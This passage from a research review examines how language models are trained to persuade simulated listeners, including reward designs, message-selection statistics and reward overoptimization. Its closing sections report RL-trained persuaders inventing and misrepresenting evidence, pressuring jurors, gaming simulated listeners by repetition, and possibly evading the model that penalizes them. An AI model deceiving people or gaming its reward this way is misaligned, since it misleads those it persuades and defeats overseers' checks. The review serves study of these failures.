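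Liu and colleagues combined the belief reward with an outcome reward and a reward for technique. The outcome reward is 3 if the listener fully accepts the proposal, 1 if it accepts on condition that something external, such as a price quote, is confirmed, −1 if it reaches no decision and −3 if it rejects the proposal. For the technique reward, a judge model reads the finished conversation and scores the persuader from 1 to 5, based on whether it asked about concerns before arguing, suited its approach to the listener and changed that approach after pushback. Subtracting 3 from the score gives a reward between −2 and 2.

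The total reward is

outcome + judge's score + λ × sum of the belief rewards

where λ is a weight, set to 0.5 in the main version. The researchers tested each trained persuader on 120 new scenarios with the same listener model.

| Training reward | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Outcome only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
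| Outcome and judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Outcome, judge and belief | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Belief only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |

Adding the belief reward to the other two raised full acceptance by 16.7 points, mainly by turning undecided conversations into acceptances. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without special training, reached 25.8%.

With 120 scenarios, chance in the test alone would rarely produce a gap of 16.7 points. But training results also vary by chance, and the comparison uses only one run with each reward. The version without the belief reward was also still improving when the researchers last tested it on new scenarios, rising from 21.7% after 60 steps to 35.8% after 80. More training might have narrowed the gap.

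### Listeners who warm up but don't commit

The belief reward alone produced the most conditional acceptances and fewer full acceptances than the outcome reward. Weighting it too heavily in the combined reward, with λ at 1 instead of 0.5, caused a similar problem. The best version reached only 30.0% full acceptance, though listeners' average final belief was the same, at +0.67. Among its conversations that ended with a belief above 0.5, 38.5% ended in full acceptance, compared with 67.0% for the main version. Further training at the higher weight lowered full acceptance to 17.5% after 80 steps, when 43.3% of listeners accepted conditionally.

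The belief reward is nearly the same for full and conditional acceptance. In the main version, its weighted total averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. A listener that accepts conditionally has already answered "yes" to nearly everything, so securing the final commitment adds almost nothing to the reward.

Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages with 13 types of move. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of full acceptance, the largest increase of any move, but also with the lowest belief rewards. Open questions about the listener's concerns had the highest belief rewards and no significant association with acceptance. Across the 13 moves, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of .001). A persuader that pursued only the belief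 reward would therefore have an incentive to keep asking sympathetic questions instead of proposing a plan.

The petition experiments found a similar gap in people between changing attitudes and collecting signatures.

Of the three weights, λ = 1 gave the highest acceptance rate during training, peaking at 58%, but the lowest on new scenarios, so a developer watching only the training figures would have missed the failure.

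### Why the judge comparison is not a clean test

More frequent scoring could explain much of the rise from 35.8% to 52.5%, apart from any advantage of belief change over ratings. The judge scored each conversation once, at the end, while the belief reward scored every turn. If all four attempts at a scenario earn the same final score, that score provides no training signal. This happened in 21% of scenarios without the belief reward and 10% with it, and in most of that 10% the belief reward still differed between attempts.

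Any score that varied from turn to turn might have helped in the same way, including a judge's. Liu and colleagues report that asking the three questions takes about 0.31 seconds per turn, as does calling a judge of the same size, so having a judge score every turn would not have been slower. They argue that the questions avoid running an additional model, but their training already ran a judge model for the final score.

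The experiment also doesn't isolate the two signals. The version that reached 52.5% kept the judge's score, and no version combined the outcome and belief rewards without that score. The belief measure includes a rating, and the judge scored technique rather than how convincing the persuader was. The results can't show whether either signal rewards longer messages, because the persuader's prompt limited every message to three sentences.

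Researchers could easily run a cleaner experiment with the same software by training one persuader on the persuasiveness question alone and another on a question about whether the listener agrees with the proposal. The same listener would score both persuaders after every turn, so their training would differ only in the question.

### Training on a listener's stated support

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a measure closer to stated belief. Their listener, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rates its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the persuader's reward is the change in that rating. After training the persuader, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they also tested it on two other listeners.

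| Listener | Change in support after one message, before → after training | Change after three rounds, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (used in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

(These figures are for PPO, one of two reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. The other gave similar results.)

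Training made the persuader more effective with all three listeners, so it had learned more than a quirk of one model. Liu and colleagues' persuader also worked on listeners it had not been trained with. In 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from 52% of its training listeners, 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5.

But the choice of listener mattered much more than the training. A single message from the untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.21 points but did not move Llama. Without a control condition, we can't tell how much of Mistral's movement was due to persuasion.

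The study did not include a rating-based reward for comparison. It also could not have revealed the kind of failure that Liu and colleagues found, because it used the change in support as both the reward and the test.

Cheng and You had 45 participants review 149 conversations between the Llama listener and a stronger persuader, DeepSeek-R1. The participants judged that the listener's belief had moved in a reasonable direction in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. Their average rating for the size of the movement was about 5 out of 7. These results show that the updates usually looked sensible to an observer, but not that the participants would have moved by the same amount themselves. People in other studies have been poor at predicting how much messages move others.

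### Do simulated beliefs move like human ones?

Moore and colleagues compared simulated listeners with people more directly. In their experiments, GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial opinion, usually over four turns, and the participant reported their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 after every message. In one group of 84 people, about half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then drifted partly back.

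The researchers then tested three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model prompted to play the listener. The second was the same kind of model with a description of related beliefs in its prompt. For the third, they built a Bayesian network, which stores probabilities for the claim under debate and a few connected beliefs. If the claim is that social media are making people stupid, a connected belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans.

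In the Bayesian design, a language model splits each message into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each one bears on. An argument that favours the persuader's side then changes the odds of a connected belief:

new odds = old odds × (1 + f × u)

where u is how strongly the argument supports the persuader's side, and f is larger when the argument is relevant and suits the listener's taste for logic, authority or emotion. With f at 0.5 and u at 0.8, the odds rise by 40%, which takes a belief from 50% to about 58%. The network works out what this implies for the main claim, and a language model writes the listener's reply.

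GPT-5.4 rated how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100, in 50 conversations of each type. Real people scored 80, the Bayesian listener 81, and both ordinary designs about 64. These ratings have the same weakness as rated persuasiveness because they come from a judge model. A listener could seem human to GPT-5.4 without changing its beliefs as people do.

The listener designs differed much less when compared with human beliefs. Moore and colleagues gave each simulated listener a real participant's reported starting beliefs, then measured how far its final beliefs and its changes in belief were from human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for both ordinary designs. Predicting from other people with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The test covered a single claim, and the researchers treat it as a pilot. About half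 of these participants barely changed their beliefs, so a simulator whose beliefs never changed would also have been close for many of them.

### A persuader that only repeats the claim

The most worrying result for training comes from a deliberately bad persuader that wrote only that the proposition was true, or only that it was false, in every turn. The ordinary simulated listener moved 7.6 points more on a 100-point scale in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, its belief moved by less than one point after GPT-5's arguments and by 89 points after the repetition. The Bayesian listener moved 6.9 points less in response to the repetition than to GPT-5.

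Moore and colleagues then ranked the repeating persuader alongside five advanced language models. It came second with the ordinary listener, first with the listener whose prompt included related beliefs, and last with the Bayesian listener. Reinforcement learning against either of the first two listeners could therefore teach a persuader to stop arguing and repeat itself. No people talked to the repeating persuader, so its failure to persuade humans is an assumption, though a very plausible one.

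Liu and colleagues' listener is probably harder to fool in this way, because its prompt tells it to end the conversation if the persuader keeps repeating itself. But the researchers wrote that rule, and their prompt for the persuader contains matching advice to ask about concerns first and never repeat a point. They acknowledge that success on their test partly measures how well a model follows this advice.

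### Training against varied listeners

Another approach is to train against listeners with different known biases. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used equations that psychologists and economists developed to describe how people update beliefs. Their listeners play a court deciding whether a defendant is guilty, with evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. For two possibilities, one of the equations is

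new odds of guilt = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds of guilt)^α

where the strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose that the odds start even and the evidence is four times as likely under guilt. A Bayesian listener would reach 80% confidence in guilt, one that underreacts (β = 0.5) would reach 67%, and one that overreacts (β = 2) would reach 94%.

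Persuaders trained against a mixture of such listeners produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change on average than persuaders trained only against Bayesian listeners. They also had an advantage when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This suggests that variety among listeners makes training more robust, but the test listeners were still language models.

Cheng and colleagues also fitted the equation above to real verdicts from 446 court sessions and gave the results to language models as instructions. The stronger models matched the verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often with these instructions than with prompts that described a persona. But each verdict is a decision about a whole trial, so this is weak evidence about how a belief changes after each message.

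### Transfer to people

Liu and colleagues did not test their persuader on people and describe transfer to human listeners as an open question. They also warn that the belief reward is only as faithful as the listener model's probabilities. Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional and leave it to future work to test whether persuaders that do well in simulation also persuade humans. Their Bayesian listener needs a separate network for each claim, which may make it impractical for large-scale training. It also does not model trust or threats to a person's identity.

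## When each signal picks the better message

Developers who test messages on people rather than simulated listeners have to choose between cheap ratings and expensive experiments. The studies of health messages, advertisements and chatbots measured such different things that their results are hard to compare directly, but a simple model of message selection puts most of them on one scale.

### What selection gains

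Suppose that a developer has k drafts, and that their true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation t. Each draft also has a score, and the scores correlate with the true effects at r. If the developer uses the draft with the highest score, the expected gain over a random draft is

gain = r × t × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for 2 drafts, 1.63 for 12, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

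The gain rises in proportion to r but very slowly with the number of drafts. A score with an r of .25 needs about 1,000 drafts to match the gain that a score with an r of .5 gets from 12. Ratings could still be the better choice, because having a language model write 1,000 drafts and a judge model rate them costs very little.

In the health studies, the higher-rated message was the more effective one in 58% of pairs. If ratings and effects both follow bell curves,

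share of pairs picked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

so 58% implies an r of about .25. The uncertainty is large. The margin of error on the 58% allows anything from 0 to .48, and correcting for noise in the experiments could raise the estimate to .36 or even .61.

The same conversion gives .22 to .45 for the judge models that picked the delta winner in 57% to 65% of pairs, but it fits this case badly because a delta is a yes-or-no outcome. The estimate of .58 for people choosing among policy messages is also very uncertain.

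For the reward model trained on belief change, we can estimate only the product r × t. The reward model raised the Llama models' effect by 2.32 points over about seven turns, choosing from 12 candidates at each turn. If every turn contributed equally, r × t was about 0.2 points per turn. An accurate reward model choosing among very similar replies could produce that result, but so could an inaccurate one choosing among varied replies, so we can't say whether it was more accurate than human raters.

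### How many respondents it takes to beat a rating

If an experiment measures each message's effect on n people, and their answers have a standard deviation of s, then

r = t / √(t² + s²/n)

Setting this equal to the r of the ratings and solving for n gives the break-even point, above which measured belief change is the better guide:

n = (s² / t²) × r² / (1 − r²)

When opinion on a yes-or-no question splits evenly, s is 50 points. With that s and an r of .25, the break-even point is about 670 respondents per message if t is 0.5 points, roughly as in the 2020 races below the presidential level. If t is 1.42 points, as for the 2018 political advertisements, the break-even point falls to about 83.

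| How the developer picks one of 12 drafts | Gain in points, t = 1.42 | Gain in points, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with an r of .25 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 100 respondents per draft | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 500 respondents per draft | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 respondents per draft | 1.55 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 respondents per draft | 2.07 | 0.47 |
| Perfect knowledge | 2.31 | 0.81 |

Ratings compare best with experiments when the drafts are nearly equal in effect, which is also when choosing well matters least.

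These numbers are illustrative. They apply an r from health messages to political advertisements, and that r may be zero. They also assume that r stays the same when t changes. Raters probably find it harder to tell nearly equal messages apart, in which case the break-even point for t = 0.5 is too high. If the ratings are more accurate than they appear, it is too low. The break-even points rise to about 180 and 1,500 respondents with an r of .36, and to about 730 and 5,900 with an r of .61.

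Experiments measure belief change more precisely if they also ask people for their views beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlate at .8, the break-even points fall by 64%, to about 30 and 240. This might have mattered to the campaigns that tested their advertisements in 2020. In races below president, they averaged 348 viewers per advertisement, which is about half the 670 needed without earlier answers but more than 240. Their surveys often recorded viewers' party and opinion of Donald Trump beforehand, which would have removed much of the noise.

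A single experiment can be very noisy even when it is part of a huge campaign. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) analyses 819 experiments from advertising campaigns that cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In 99 experiments, the advertisement had a statistically significant effect at the 10% level, but about 82 would be expected by chance if no advertisement worked. After a correction for multiple testing, 27 remained significant. These tests only measured whether an advertisement had any effect, and it is harder to tell which of two effective advertisements works better.

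### Noise and bias

The break-even calculation assumes that errors in ratings are random, so they shrink as more people rate the message. But if most raters prefer confident wording, adding raters won't reduce the error this causes.

An invented score shows the difference. Suppose that

score = substance + 2 × style + average rater error

where substance and style are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. One rater's error has a standard deviation of 3, so the average error of n raters has one of 3 / √n. If only substance changes beliefs, the correlation between score and effect is

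r = 1 / √(1 + 4 + 9/n)

r is .41 with 10 raters, .44 with 100, and .45 with an unlimited number. In an experiment without bias, r would approach 1 as the number of raters grew.

Stronger selection then picks messages with more style. The table assumes unlimited raters, which removes noise, and gives all values in standard deviations. The last column assumes that the true effect is substance − 0.2 × style², so a little style does almost no harm but a lot puts readers off.

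| Drafts | Style of the winner | Gain if style has no effect | Gain if too much style puts readers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | −0.09 |

If style has no effect on beliefs, the bias wastes more than half of the possible gain, but rating more drafts still helps. If too much style puts readers off, the gain peaks at around a dozen drafts, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is slightly worse than a random one, even though the developer would see the score keep rising as drafts were added. An r estimated from ordinary messages may not hold for the most extreme ones, which weakens the case for rating 1,000 drafts cheaply.

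*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar rise and fall in real reward models. The study used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to supply labels, then fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to those labels. With harder optimization against the proxy, the gold score first rose and then declined. The labels contained no human taste for style, but the proxy had its own mistakes. A fitted reward model's mistakes are as repeatable as a bias, so selection can exploit them. More labels reduce such mistakes.

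Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more labels help. In their model, as in the selection formula, true rewards follow a bell curve, here with standard deviation σ, and the developer chooses among them using comparisons. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far selection or training has moved the outputs from the original model's. For best-of-k selection, K is about log k − (k − 1)/k, or 1.6 for 12 candidates.

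Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slowly. If p is 5%, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 5.3 with 10 million. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in line with log(pM), since optimizing harder than the data support risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results when they tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

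The same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so this evidence concerns noise and limited data. If human raters preferred confident wording, and developers judged the trained model by further ratings, the law could fit just as well even as the model's effect on beliefs fell.

### Biases in measured belief change

Measured belief change has its own equivalent of style, because part of it may be short-lived or a wish to please the researcher. This affects the ranking only if it differs between messages, for instance if one draft makes it much more obvious than the others what the researcher hopes to hear. Write b for the standard deviation of these differences between messages, and t for that of the lasting effects. If the two are unrelated, the highest r that any number of respondents can achieve is

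t / √(t² + b²)

If b equals t, the ceiling is .71, and it falls to .25 only when b is nearly four times t. So measured belief change can be quite badly biased and still be the better guide, given enough respondents. But the .25 is based on the 58% figure, which comes from comparing ratings with measured effects that may have contained the same biases, so the correlation between ratings and lasting effects could be lower or higher than .25.

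Developers could exclude effects that fade by asking people again a month later, but this is expensive. In the study of 76,977 participants, about 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If every message's effect shrinks to 40%, so does t, and the break-even point rises 6.25-fold, from 83 respondents to about 520, or from 670 to about 4,200. A delayed question is useful only if some messages' effects fade faster than others, and it makes most sense for a few finalists.

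Better measurement of belief change cannot fix the problem of false claims. If an invented statistic changes beliefs, the score is correct, but the developer has left accuracy out of the goal. Choosing replies by predicted belief change lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points in the Llama models.

### Rating first, testing second

A developer could combine ratings and experiments by collecting ratings for many drafts, discarding most of the drafts, and using the experiment's respondents to test the rest. The selection model predicts the following for a developer with 60 drafts and 6,000 respondents if ratings have an r of .25.

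| Method | Gain in points, t = 1.42 | Gain in points, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest-rated draft, with no experiment | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Test all 60 drafts on 100 people each | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Test 12 random drafts on 500 people each | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| Test the 12 highest-rated drafts on 500 people each | 1.68 | 0.34 |

Screening first works best in both cases and is fairly safe. If the ratings are pure noise, the developer still gets the gain from testing 12 random drafts and loses only the cost of the ratings. The serious risk is that the raters are biased towards bad drafts, because a good draft they reject never reaches the experiment. Testing a few low-rated drafts alongside the finalists would show whether this is happening.

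The ratings remain useful after the screening. If their errors are unrelated to the experiment's, combining the two scores with the right weights helps as much as adding the break-even number of respondents to each message's test. When t is 1.42, a free rating with an r of .25 would therefore replace 83 respondents per message. The right weights depend on r, which nobody knows with any precision.

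Two COVID-19 projects used this order. One was Pink and colleagues' contest, which narrowed 56 messages to four. The other is described in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022). A market research firm surveyed about 800 people to find the most appealing ways to promote Louisiana's CovidDefense app. In February 2021 the researchers ran 14 versions as Google advertisements in a randomized field experiment, some opening with "Get notified of COVID exposure" and others with "Reduce COVID infections". Both openings had done well in the survey, so the experiment could compare them with each other but could not show whether a message dropped after the survey would have worked better.

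### Adding a penalty for falsehood

Developers can also keep belief change as the reward but subtract a penalty for dishonesty. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated listeners in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. (They are a different team from the one that gave a chatbot heart-rate data.) Their persuader plays a prosecutor at the Old Bailey and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger language model, that the defendant is guilty. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence much easier to spot than in an open debate about politics.

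Without a penalty, reinforcement learning made the persuaders more effective and less honest. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10% confidence in guilt, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. This behavior carried over to two situations outside training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Across 8,800 conversations, inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to change their belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with belief change. Logical argument was also associated with belief change, so honest persuasion was possible, but the reward did not favor it over deception. In the human conversations, false claims did not persuade significantly better than true ones, so a language model may be easier to fool than a person.

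The penalty subtracted 0.3 for each type of misaligned tactic that a judge model found, on a scale where moving the juror's belief from 0% to 100% earned 1. A tactic therefore had to add 30 percentage points to be worth using. The table shows approximate changes during training for persuaders with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Types of misaligned tactic per case | Shift in the juror's belief |
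|---|---|---|
| Belief change only | up by more than 25% | +76% and +132% |
| Belief change with penalty | −57% and −55% | +27% and +26% |
| The same, after imitating clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% and −61% | +31% and +49% |

The penalty worked but removed most of the added persuasiveness. The results were better on both counts when the persuader first imitated clean examples, probably because it then had some effective honest tactics to build on.

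Simpler remedies had little lasting effect. Telling the persuader which tactics were misaligned reduced their use at first, but the effect wore off during training. Training taught it to recognize invented evidence almost perfectly, but it still used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

Wei and colleagues found that the penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as threats, more than distortive ones, such as false information. This may be partly because the penalty applied only once per case to each type of tactic, so a persuader that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent more without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim would be a better test.

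The same model also played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from persuaders learning to write things that this model doesn't detect. In a political version, a fact-checking model would have to apply the penalty to claims about the real world, where it has no fixed list of evidence. Training would favour false claims that the fact-checker misses, so people would need to check a sample of what the trained persuader writes.
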